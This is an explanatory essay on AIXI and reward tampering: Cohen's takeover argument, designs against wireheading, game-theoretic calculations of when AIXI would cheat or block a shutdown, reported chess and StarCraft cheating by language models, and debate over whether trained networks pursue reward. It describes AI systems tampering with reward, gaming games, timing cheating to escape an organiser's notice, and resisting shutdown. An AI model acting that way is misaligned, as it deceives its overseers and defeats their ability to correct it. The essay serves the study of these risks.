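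Whether the agent can take over depends on what it can reach. BoMAI, the variant of AIXI in a sealed room, is an attempt to limit that reach. Designers might instead rely on other AI systems to guard the agent. Cohen objects that guards trained by reward would have the same incentive to control their own rewards. A more capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse.

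The assumptions about bias, cost and takeover are plausible for an AIXI with cameras, robots and a long horizon, but Cohen and colleagues do not derive them from the formula.

### Reward as a teacher's message

The designers in the example care about the world, and they use the number only to tell the agent about it. When AIXI Labs, a research organisation that studies AI safety through variants of AIXI, announced its launch in July 2026, one commenter objected that AIXI solves the wrong problem, because its mathematics leaves out the purpose of reward, which is to bring about some behaviour. The commenter was not surprised that agents built to maximise the number disregard what it was meant to communicate, since the reward "never had to be an effective signal" in the problem they solve.

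The commenter proposed an assistance game as a better model. In such a game, a machine succeeds by advancing a person's goal, but it doesn't know what the goal is. It treats what the person says and does as evidence about the goal. Forging a reward would then teach the machine nothing useful about the goal, just as a student who wants to write better learns nothing useful by forging a teacher's mark on an essay.

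The paper does consider machines of this sort. Its idealised agent learns about its goal from observations, which don't have to be rewards. Cohen discusses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person and infers what the person is trying to achieve. Suppose the person's actions reach the machine as a recording. The machine might infer that the person is trying to do something useful in the world. But the actions also reliably put a recording of human actions into the machine. If the machine took that to be the goal, it would seize the recording equipment and keep feeding human-like actions into it.

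Cohen concedes that a machine might find this second reading less plausible than an agent finds the camera hypothesis. The commenter went further, finding it strange that the paper combines an extremely capable learner with a very crude model of how the person communicates. The commenter also objected that the paper ranks the possible goals by a rough analogy with AIXI, although AIXI is not a solution to the assistance game. The commenter added that people know that everything they observe reaches them through their senses, yet they still learn what other people want.

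The example of people shows that a learner can understand its own sensors without mistaking them for the goal, but it doesn't show how people do this. They may have a strong initial bias towards goals that concern the world, the kind of bias that Cohen assumes an advanced agent lacks. An assistance game therefore moves the problem to the machine's prior over goals. If this prior gives substantial weight to goals about recordings, the machine can still draw the wrong conclusion.

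The objection also doesn't change what AIXI would do, because AIXI counts only the rewards it receives, whatever its teacher meant by them. The commenter argues well against using AIXI as a model of a machine built to assist people, but it is still a fair model of one built to maximise a number.

### Maximising something other than the signal

If maximising were enough to cause tampering, every agent that maximised anything would do it. The equations in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* show why this is false. They compare an agent that maximises reward with one that maximises a fixed utility function *u*, which scores states of the world. For a single action *a*, the two agents calculate

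$$V_{\text{reward}}(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,r\qquad\qquad V_{u}(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

where *B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability of receiving reward *r* in that state. As in the earlier exchange of AIXI's goal, the predictions stay the same and only the score changes.

Suppose honest work would raise the number on the magic box to 0.6, but if the agent spent its time taping a 1 over the camera, the number would fall to 0.3. The reward maximiser compares camera readings of 0.6 and 1, so it tapes over the camera. An agent whose utility is the number it believes is on the box compares 0.6 with 0.3, so it works. It understands the camera just as well as the reward maximiser, but it places no value on a false reading.

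The paper relates this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user the most pleasant delusions but leave the user useless to the real world. A reward maximiser would enter the machine, but an agent with a suitable utility function would not.

Bill Hibbard had proposed such agents in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and its utility function scores what happens in that model. Hibbard compares this to watching a film, which changes the viewer's model of a make-believe world but not of the real one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that such an agent might still experiment with a delusion box to learn how it works, but would have no reason to stay in it.

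The designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, which is especially difficult for AIXI because its models are arbitrary programs. A program can predict every percept correctly without a variable that stands for a diamond or a happy person, and two equally accurate programs may represent the same diamond in completely different ways.

Defining utility over states of the world doesn't by itself prevent tampering, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. For example, if *u*(*s*) is the reward that the sensor reports in state *s*, then *u* is formally a utility function over states, but an agent that maximises it will tamper with the sensor. For the proof to work, *u* must ignore the part of the state that describes the agent's delusions.

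So the incentive to tamper comes from scoring the signal, but some of the other dangers come from maximisation itself. Cohen says even an agent convinced of the box hypothesis might seek power to make sure things go well. If the box were perfect, seeking power would then be good by definition. A human-written utility function would be less reliable, and an agent maximising it would still have reason to protect itself and gather resources.

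### Learning the utility function from rewards

Rewards are convenient because people can give them without writing down what they want. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method that is meant to keep this advantage. In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function.

The most obvious version doesn't help, because an agent that can choose its own evidence can make itself believe in a goal that is easy to satisfy. The paper proves that such an agent assigns every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

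In a chess example, the agent can draw or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth +1, while a draw is worth 0 either way. If it loses and also rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, only the hypothesis that losing is worth +1 will fit that report. The agent therefore expects to become certain that losing is worth +1, so it gives the plan a value of 1.

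The remedy is to restrict the agent to actions that pass a consistency test. For every state an action might lead to, the agent's probability of observing each reward must match the probability implied by its beliefs about the utility function. Before a game is lost, those beliefs imply a probability of 2/3 for −1 and 1/3 for +1. With the sensor fixed at +1, the agent is certain to observe +1. These probabilities don't match, so the agent may not fix the sensor.

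| Plan | Value without the test | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the game level | 0 | Yes |
| Lose and leave the sensor alone | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose and fix the sensor at 1 | 1 | No |

With the test, the agent keeps the game level and can still learn. In the paper's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't tell you whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk there should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door breaks this rule, because you know in advance what you will see.

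The paper proves that, among the permitted actions, the agent's value depends only on the state of the world and the agent's current beliefs about the utility function. In a small simulation with 20 states, the reward maximiser always chose a state in which a delusion gave it the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states without a delusion.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the designers can supply a suitable range of possible utility functions and make the agent's two sets of predictions agree whenever its sensors are working. One of these functions might be "utility is whatever reward I observe", which is consistent with every reward the agent could receive, whether or not it has tampered. The 2016 paper identified this difficulty, which Cohen and colleagues made central in 2022, and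 suggested that such functions might have too little prior weight to matter.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish an agent's tampering with its reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, from its tampering with the information that goes into that program.

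Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. At each step, the agent receives

$$R=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The two θ values should be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they start out reversed. If the agent passes the user's tile, the user corrects the values. The agent can also step on two other tiles that switch the values between −1 and +1.

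Suppose the agent can reach one diamond and two rocks. It earns 1 per step if it does the task as intended, 2 if it avoids the user and brings only the rocks, and 3 if it sets both values to +1 and brings everything. The table shows how agents with different designs behave and how they score on what the user wanted.

| How the agent judges its plans | What it does | Diamonds minus rocks |
|---|---|---|
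| By the rewards it will actually receive | Sets both values to +1 and brings everything | −1 |
| By today's reward function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own actions | Avoids the user and the switches, and brings the rocks | −2 |
| By today's reward function, as if it would never change | Passes the user, accepts the correction and brings the diamond | 1 |
| By the reward function the user intends, which it has to infer | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then brings the diamond | 1 |
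| By the reward function it would have ended up with if it had gone to the user and stayed there | Brings the diamond | 1 |

The agent that scores worst doesn't tamper with the switches. It judges the future by its present reward function and foresees that a correction would make it act against that function, so it avoids being corrected. The next agent also uses its present reward function, but it plans as if all its later actions will serve that function. It therefore has no reason to prevent or seek a correction, and it meets the user along the way.

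The agent that infers the user's intentions plays a kind of assistance game, and it does well here if it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. But it never observes the intended rewards, so its designers have to specify how the user's behaviour relates to those rewards. If the designers get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It also has an incentive to gather information, which could be a problem if it used force to question the user. The agent in the last row needs to know how the user would have responded if it had behaved differently, and it may ignore a correction that the user wouldn't have made in that case.

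These results hold only under certain conditions. For example, the agent's reward function must affect the world just through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. A standard reward maximiser covers all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area. Changing the reward function wouldn't help, because the function is already correct and the false information comes from the agent's altered view.

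One solution is to base rewards on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The reward function could then give a reward only if the agent took one step up, went right and stopped, which is the best way to deliver the diamond on this map. The history would include any detour to collect fake diamonds, so the agent would get no reward for taking one. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is rarely practical, because anyone who could specify the correct actions in such detail could usually program them directly.

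The other solution follows Hibbard and bases rewards on what the agent believes. An agent that remembers taping pictures to its lens should still believe that the diamond is where the agent left it. The reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose one predictive model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the original model would encourage the opposite behaviour when used with the retrained one. The agent might also find beliefs that earn it more reward because the reward function misinterprets them.

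Everitt and colleagues conclude that a combination of these designs can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering, however capable the agent becomes. They consider this more promising than isolating or encrypting the reward process, since a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. However, the designs do not provide a good reward function. If the designers forgot to penalise crushing people on the way to the goal area, an agent that never tampered would still have no reason to avoid it.

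### Choosing a utility function for AIXI

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the most general treatment of AIXI with aims other than reward. It replaces the sum of rewards with any continuous function of the agent's history and proves that an optimal policy exists for each such function. Continuity here roughly means that events far enough in the future can change the function's value only slightly. Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI's drive to maximise reward would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it, and that a utility function people can specify might therefore be useful for safety.

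With an arbitrary utility function, the designers must also decide how to treat programs that stop printing. If stopping means death, they must assign a utility to every history that ends. Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to interpret stopping as a failure to predict what comes next, which leaves the agent ignorant of the rest. They then use a method of averaging, the Choquet integral, which is in effect equivalent to giving each history that ends the worst possible continuation.

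Assuming the worst about the steps lost to death can change whether AIXI takes a gamble. In the earlier example, with a 50% risk of death and 100 steps left, an agent with rewards between −1 and 0 tampered because death counted as 0 and working was worth −40. If the agent instead counts the 100 lost steps as −100, tampering is worth 0.5 × (−100) = −50, which is worse than −40, so the agent keeps working. It makes the same choice when rewards run from 0 to 1, so its decision no longer depends on where the designers set zero on the reward scale.

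Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's reward signal with a utility function that designers must specify, but this function still scores a history of actions and percepts. A designer could choose one that gives high scores to pictures of diamonds, and the mathematics does not show which function would give high scores only to real ones.

Designers could try to avoid this by defining utility by what people value, but the agent can change people as well as cameras. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, treats changing people as a separate problem from self-delusion. An agent that always uses people's latest values gains by making people easier to please, while one that uses their values from a fixed date has a reason to resist any later update.

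Hibbard proposes using current values but checking each action for its effect on them. The agent uses its model to simulate how people would rate the same events before and after the action. Suppose they would have rated the outcome 0.4 before the action, but the action changes them so that they rate it 0.9. The increase comes from the change in the people, so the agent assigns the action a value of zero.

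The strictest version of this rule rejects an action if it raises the ratings at any later time, while looser versions use the average or the trend. Any of them could also penalise an action that taught people to appreciate something worthwhile. The agent learns which actions to avoid by generalising from past cases, and Hibbard finds it "hard to imagine a proof" that this will stop it from corrupting people. He suggests that designers may have to settle for estimating how likely the method is to work.

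## How AIXI would play a game, and when it would cheat

The commenter who said in 2022 that AIXI would break in to reach its reward button also said it would win at chess if winning were rewarded. The section on games in Hutter's 2003 paper supports the chess claim, but only under certain conditions. Those conditions also help show when AIXI would follow the rules.

### When AIXI plays minimax

Hutter considers games such as chess, in which two players with opposite interests take turns. A function *V* gives the final result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If both players are perfectly rational, the best strategy is minimax, which means choosing the move with the best result that the opponent can't prevent:

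$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\min_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_n}\min_{o_n}V(a_1o_1\ldots a_no_n)$$

Here *a* is the agent's move, *o* is the opponent's reply and *n* is the number of rounds. AIXI's formula alternates in the same way, but it averages over the opponent's replies, while minimax takes the worst one. Hutter states that the two give the same moves for an agent that already knows its environment, provided that the opponent plays minimax, the only reward is the result at the end, and the horizon reaches the end of the game. A minimax opponent's reply is certain, so the average is just the value of that reply, which is the worst one for the agent.

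The horizon matters because AIXI gets no reward until the game ends. In a 40-move game, an AIXI that looks five moves ahead would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another. Deep Blue couldn't search to the end either, but it had a function for scoring unfinished positions, whereas AIXI's formula adds up only rewards.

AIXI's choice of move also depends on how it expects its opponent to play. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and AIXI can either play safe and draw, or set a trap that wins if the opponent misses the right reply and loses otherwise. Minimax assumes the opponent will find the right reply, so it values the trap at 0 and plays safe. If AIXI thinks the opponent will miss the reply with probability *q*, it values the trap at *q*, so it sets the trap when *q* is above 0.5. Hutter expects AIXI to find and exploit such weaknesses.

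### Learning the game

AIXI starts without knowing the rules, and Hutter describes informally how it might learn them. Each game gives it only one informative reward, which comes too late to help in that game, so it needs to play a series of them. At first it makes many illegal moves and always loses. If every illegal move immediately loses the game, it soon learns which moves are legal.

AIXI then learns which positions lose, and which positions lead to those, so it can delay losing. This raises its total reward, because each loss subtracts 1, an ordinary move subtracts nothing, and longer games mean fewer losses within its horizon. Hutter remarks that avoiding checkmate for 20, 30 or 40 moves against a master would already be quite an achievement. Eventually AIXI wins by luck, or guesses from the symmetry of the game that checkmating the opponent will be rewarded. Once it knows all the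 rules, it plays minimax and beats every grandmaster.

If this takes too long, a teacher can reward individual moves. Hutter suggests adjusting the standard so that about half of AIXI's moves count as good, because each reward then carries the most information. He doesn't prove that AIXI would learn this way, and he notes that playing games in general is nearly as hard as general intelligence. The account also assumes a reasonable prior, because with a dogmatic one AIXI might never try the moves it needs to learn about.

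AIXI can model any opponent that a program could imitate, because one of its environment programs can contain both the game and the opponent. It can't model another AIXI this way, because no program can compute AIXI's choices. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) solve this problem with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that lets agents reason about others like themselves. They prove that players who know the rules of a repeated game come to play close to a Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain much by changing strategy alone.

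Wyeth and colleagues prove a similar result for players who don't know the rules, but for a different kind of agent. This agent picks a hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts on it for a while before picking again, so it explores more than AIXI does.

### The board and the room

Deep Blue could analyze only chess positions. It had 480 chips built for chess (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). On each chip, an eight-by-eight grid of circuits, one for each square of the board, generated the possible moves, and other circuits scored the position on features such as king safety and pawn structure. During the 1997 match against Kasparov, the machine examined an average of 126 million positions per second in its longer searches.

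All of these positions were arrangements of chess pieces. Deep Blue couldn't represent the referee, the scoresheet or its own power supply, and a faster version would only have searched further into the game. Its designers could adjust the weight of each feature, but they couldn't add new features to the finished chips.

AIXI's programs have no such restriction, because they have to predict whatever AIXI perceives. If AIXI watches the board through a camera, a good program may need to describe the table, the lighting and the person who records the result. How much AIXI can affect these things depends on the actions available to it.

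| Player | What its search can cover | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Chess positions | Choose a chess move |
| AIXI that outputs only chess moves | Anything its percepts give evidence about | Choose a chess move, perhaps for its effect on people |
| AIXI with a robot arm | Anything its percepts give evidence about | Move pieces, change the scoresheet or guard the plug |

Hutter noticed that a robot arm playing chess could move the wrong piece or knock pieces over, and he suggested treating any illegal move as a loss that ends the game. The rules of chess would then matter to AIXI only through their effect on its reward, so they would restrain it only to the extent that it expects someone to notice a violation and enforce the penalty.

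The power supply raises a similar problem. Take the earlier chess program with a losing "switched off" state and a move that prevents it. If the program treats the switch as one of its opponent's possible replies, then under minimax it assumes the opponent will use it. Every ordinary move then counts as a loss, however unlikely a shutdown is, so the program chooses the preventive move unless that loses too.

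Suppose AIXI has a 60% chance of winning a game and expects a 1% chance that someone will switch it off, which it has learned would make it lose. Preventing this would raise its chance of winning by at most 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. AIXI would block the switch if doing so otherwise lowered its chance of winning by less than that, and would play on if not.

A programmer could subtract points for the action that prevents a shutdown. This is easy in a game tree, where that action has its own label. It is much harder for a robot, whose actions are movements, or a language model, whose actions are words. Either could prevent a shutdown through a long chain of effects, so the programmer would have to specify which movements or words to penalize.

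### When cheating pays

Suppose AIXI is playing an opponent that it can't beat. The best legal result is a draw, worth 0.5. AIXI could also do something outside the rules, such as altering the record of the game. With probability *p*, this gives it a recorded win worth 1. Otherwise someone notices and AIXI forfeits the game, which is worth 0. It cheats if

$$p\times1+(1-p)\times0>0.5$$

so it cheats whenever *p* is above 0.5. The trap led to the same condition, with *q* in place of *p*. AIXI's formula treats a gamble within the rules and a gamble against them in the same way, and only the probabilities and rewards can make it prefer one to the other.

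AIXI has less reason to cheat against a weak opponent. If legal play wins 95% of the time and loses otherwise, cheating has to succeed more than 95% of the time to be worthwhile.

Over a series of games, cheating can be worthwhile at much lower odds. Suppose that AIXI doesn't know whether a certain trick works, but that it either works every time or never does. A failed attempt costs only the current game. With *N* games left, AIXI should try the trick now if

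$$pN+(1-p)\times0.5\,(N-1)>0.5N\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{1}{N+1}$$

The threshold is 1/2 for a single game, 1/11 for ten games and about 0.1% for a thousand. If the program in which the trick works is ten bits longer than the only alternative, *p* is 1/1025 and AIXI tries the trick when it has more than 1,024 games left. For an AIXI that has seen only chess moves, the difference might be the 1,000 bits from the earlier example, and no realistic series of games would be long enough to make the trick worth trying.

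Harsher penalties can delay cheating without preventing it. Suppose that in a ten-game match, each attempt to cheat has an independent 80% chance of success, and the first failure means a forfeit and a ban from the remaining games.

| Policy | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Draw all ten games | 5.00 |
| Cheat from the first game | 3.57 |
| Draw seven games, then cheat in the last three | 5.45 |

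AIXI would choose the last policy because it is the best available. A ban early in the match would deprive it of many future draws, but by the eighth game it has little left to lose. An organiser would see no warning in the first seven games.

AIXI would also stop trying to win if something else gave it more reward. A win after 40 moves brings a reward of 1, while a button that gives 1 at every step would bring 40 over the same period. If AIXI had learned about such a button and could press it safely, it would stop playing chess, unless it needed to keep playing to hide what it was doing.

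### What the approximations did

The best-known computable approximation of AIXI is the Pac-Man player mentioned earlier, from *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009). It replaces AIXI's infinite set of programs with a limited family of models that predict the next bit from recent ones, and it samples possible futures instead of calculating all of them. The table gives its results in three games.

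| Game | Rewards | Average reward per cycle | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | Win 2, draw 1, loss −2, illegal move −3 | 0.60 | 0.67 for winning every game in three moves |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased player | Win 1, draw 0, loss −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 is the best possible |
| Kuhn poker, a game with three cards | Chips won or lost | 0.06 | About 0.056 per round is the best possible |

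The rock-paper-scissors opponent repeats rock after winning with rock and otherwise plays at random. A minimax player would choose at random and average 0. The best policy is to play scissors whenever the opponent is choosing at random. Scissors does as well as any other move in that round, and if it loses to rock, the opponent will play rock again and paper is certain to win. The agent gets this certain win in a quarter of all rounds and averages 0 in the others, so its overall average is 0.25.

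Planning several steps ahead made the largest difference in a game with a tiger behind one door and gold behind another. The agent starts in a chair, where it can listen for the tiger for a small penalty, but it has to stand up before it can open a door. It averaged a reward of 3.97 per cycle with full planning, but −0.97 with a simpler planner that compared only the immediate actions and chose later ones at random. An agent that can plan like this could also gather information before deciding whether to cheat.

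In a version of Pac-Man with limited vision, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which Veness and colleagues call the main subtlety it missed. But their list of rewards includes none for catching a ghost, so chasing ghosts could help only indirectly, and the agent looked just four moves ahead.

None of these games gave the agent a way to change its score except by playing. Veness and colleagues also say that their agent couldn't realistically handle real images or sound, so it couldn't have modelled a referee. They had to make it explore at random because it couldn't feasibly plan far enough ahead to explore as AIXI would.

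Later approximations faced similar limits. In 2017, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter reported experiments with the AIXIjs mazes in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Even a six-by-six maze with two kinds of tile has about 70 billion possible layouts, too many for an agent to list, so they had to build in some knowledge of the maze.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced an agent that learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action, without simulating its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. In biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and a small grid, it did better than the 2009 agent when both had the same limited computing time. The 2009 agent can reach optimal play, but needs far more computation.

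Kim and Lee's agent also never stops taking occasional random actions, so it would eventually try any cheat that takes a single action. AIXI might never try such a cheat if it expected the attempt to fail.

### Language models that cheated at games

Language models can act on the computer that runs a game, so they can cheat in ways these small agents could not. In 2025 Palisade Research told several models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them. According to *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025), the models played black and entered their moves through a command line that also gave them access to other parts of the system.

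OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 cheated without any suggestion that they should. Some models used Stockfish to choose their moves, and some altered the game's files. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only after the researchers prompted them to.

The researchers also gave the models a place to write out their reasoning. Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) quotes o1-preview, which wrote when it was losing that the task was to win and "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

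An AIXI rewarded for a recorded win would probably have cheated as well. Its chance of winning legally would have been close to zero, so even a small chance of getting away with cheating would have been worth taking. But all the models faced the same opponent and only some cheated unprompted, so the poor odds can't fully explain the cheating. The models may have differed in whether they noticed the opportunity or in how they understood the instruction to win. o1-preview's note is about the wording of the task and doesn't mention any reward.

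echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* describes a small experiment from September 2026, with 20 runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a test of its own chess ability. The model used its opponent's chess engine in three of ten ordinary runs. In the other ten, the prompt included a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity that didn't mention chess engines. The model didn't use the engine in any of those runs, and it lost all ten.

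This is weak evidence that the agreement worked. If it had made no difference, there would still have been about a one in ten chance that all three cases of cheating fell in the ordinary group. echohive also cites a published study with a different setup, in which 18 of 20 agents used the engine. If the agreement did work, the agents differ from AIXI, which would ignore any text, including an appeal to honesty, that didn't change the rewards it expected.

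GPT-6 Astra also reportedly cheated in a StarCraft tournament between bots that AI models had developed. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) reports that it downloaded and ran a leading bot written by people, which started a debate about whether this was rule-breaking or resourcefulness. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes the gaming site Kotaku's account that the model changed its strategy while struggling to keep up with its competitors. In the forfeit example, AIXI also has a stronger reason to cheat when it is losing, because it has less to gain from legal play.

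Newer models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December 2026 report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

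## Whether trained AI systems pursue reward as AIXI does

A model that has stopped cheating may now aim to do its tasks properly, or it may have learned that graders mark cheating down. Its behaviour would look the same in either case while a grader is watching. AIXI's aim is not in doubt, because its formula maximises reward. Developers don't write such a formula into a language model. They start with a network that has learned to predict text, let it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and use the scores to adjust the network's parameters. Whether the trained model pursues reward depends on how those adjustments change the network.

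### Reward as a force that shapes a network

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is generally not what a trained network aims at. He was discussing policy-gradient methods, which developers now use to train language models on rewards. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. When a network with parameters θ takes action *a* in situation *s* and earns reward *R*, the algorithm changes the parameters by

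$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here α is a fixed step size, *b* is a baseline such as the average of recent rewards, and the last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. An above-average reward makes the network more likely to repeat the action, and a below-average one makes it less likely to. The network doesn't have to predict reward, or even represent it, to choose its next action.

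Turner's example is an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the processing that led up to it, such as recognising a piece of trash and gripping it. AIXI would press the button itself if it expected more reward from doing so. But even if Turner's AI later learns what the button does, its training has never strengthened a plan to press it, so on Turner's account the AI has no particular reason to make one. If the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button by accident at each step, it has about a 1% chance of pressing it within 10,000 steps, and training can't reinforce pressing until that happens.

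An AI that had come to care about putting trash away might even avoid the button, because it could foresee that pressing it would strengthen its tendency to press and lead it to stop dealing with the trash. But Quintin Pope, a researcher whose conversations with Turner shaped the argument, remarked that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its aims. So a system could seize its reward button without caring about reward. Unlike AIXI, it would then go back to collecting trash.

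Turner also answered two arguments for expecting trained systems to aim at reward. The first is that certain learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest possible reward, and that policy might include tampering. He replied that the proofs don't apply to real agents, because they require the agent to try every action at least once, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. The second argument is that training selects networks for high reward and will therefore produce networks that want it. Turner pointed out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing organisms that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches the only red object in a maze, training equally favours agents that seek red objects and agents that seek reward.

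He did not claim that trained systems never care about reward, and he expected it to be a secondary motive in generally intelligent ones. People probably learn in a partly similar way, and he guessed that most would choose the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza over a pizza they wouldn't enjoy.

Turner accepted the argument about AIXI. He said AIXI would kill people and then tamper with its reward forever, unless the reward were something like a constant. But he called this "not practically relevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. As far as he knew, no system trained by reinforcement learning approaches AIXI as it improves.

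One of Turner's replies to critics is now much weaker. They had asked why an agent early in training shouldn't think "putting trash away will lead to reward" and then have that thought reinforced. He answered that an agent in a blue room might just as well think that putting trash away will make the wall blue, and that there was no reason to consider either thought. In 2025 he added that he hadn't understood how language-model pretraining would make thoughts about reward possible from the start. The pretraining text includes descriptions of graders and reward functions, so a model learns about them before it receives its first reward. Turner now says that training on human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts, and that the question is empirical.

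### How much of the work is search

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that Turner's account neglects planning. REINFORCE, a model-free method, strengthens or weakens behaviour directly, while model-based methods use a model of the environment to plan ahead.

The two argued about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network estimates how good a position is. A search program tries out sequences of moves and uses the network's estimate wherever it stops before the end of the game. With more search, more sequences reach the end, where the actual result replaces the estimate. Gwern concluded that the network is only a store of precomputed search results, and that the system as a whole optimises its reward. As evidence, Gwern noted that programs of this type, which are rewarded for winning regardless of the margin, give up pieces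 or territory when they are ahead to make victory safer, and take big risks when they are behind.

Turner disagreed, because AlphaZero plays extremely well even without the search. He thought the important question was how much of a system's optimisation comes from explicit search for reward at run time. All of AIXI's does, but he thought most of AlphaZero's comes from the learned estimates, which were shaped by past rewards but may track something that only used to accompany reward.

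A small calculation shows how this share can decide what a program does. Suppose a program compares plans of ten steps. It predicts the reward correctly for the first *d* steps and relies on a learned estimate for the rest. Honest work pays 0.6 per step, and the estimate agrees. Tampering pays 1 per step, but the program never tampered in training, and its estimate for such an unfamiliar situation is 0.2 per step. It therefore scores honest work at 6 and tampering at

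$$d+0.2\,(10-d)=2+0.8\,d$$

| Steps searched (*d*) | Score for work | Score for tampering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | Work |
| 4 | 6.0 | 5.2 | Work |
| 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Tie |
| 6 | 6.0 | 6.8 | Tamper |
| 10 | 6.0 | 10.0 | Tamper |

Turner's view fits the program that searches four steps, and Gwern's fits the one that searches six. The four-step program could also come to favour tampering without searching any deeper. If it tampered once by accident and its training continued, the estimate would rise towards 1, and a shallow search would then be enough.

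The example assumes that the program can foresee tampering, which AlphaZero can't. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says that "optimal control" might be a better name than reinforcement learning for programs like it, because their designers supply the rules of the environment. AlphaZero searches only positions in a game, as Deep Blue did. In those positions, winning always brings the reward and nothing else does, so AlphaZero's play can't show whether it pursues winning or reward.

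Gwern also regarded model-free training as a first stage that can lead to planning. Evolution is a crude process of this kind, and it produced animals that plan. A policy-gradient method might likewise produce a network that internally searches for ways to get reward, so knowing how developers trained a system doesn't settle where it falls in Turner's distinction.

Cohen starts from the problem that reinforcement learning is supposed to solve, which is to write a program that learns how its actions lead to rewards and then picks actions to maximise them. By that standard, a network that pursues something that only accompanied reward in the past hasn't fully solved the problem. Another commenter predicted, much as Cohen does, that AI would develop towards planning for reward. Turner replied that directly optimising reward had not worked at scale, and asked why that should change. This part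 of the disagreement is about how AI engineering will develop, which AIXI's mathematics can't settle.

### Agents that learn to predict their reward

Steve Byrnes, who thinks that human brains use a form of model-based reinforcement learning, takes a middle position in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. The agents he describes plan, so they are definitely trying to achieve something. But they judge plans by what they have learned from experience about which situations bring reward, because they can't apply their true reward function to an imagined plan. Byrnes calls these learned evaluations desires. Whenever a reward differs from the prediction, a separate process adjusts the desires. Whether the agent comes to desire the reward signal itself depends on which of its concepts this process credits for the reward.

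Byrnes calls one consideration "finders keepers". A child learns early that candy is rewarding, and much later that certain brain signals accompany the same reward. By then candy already predicts the reward, so there is no error left to correct, and the idea of the brain signals gains no appeal. A simple learning rule shows the effect. Let the predicted reward be the sum of the weights *w* of the concepts the agent has in mind, and after each reward *r*, change each of those weights by

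$$\Delta w_i=\alpha\Bigl(r-\sum_j w_j\Bigr)$$

If the agent learns about candy first and the reward is 1, candy's weight reaches 1. When the agent later learns the concept of the signal, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the signal's weight stays at 0. If the agent has both concepts from the first reward, they share the credit and each ends up with a weight of 0.5.

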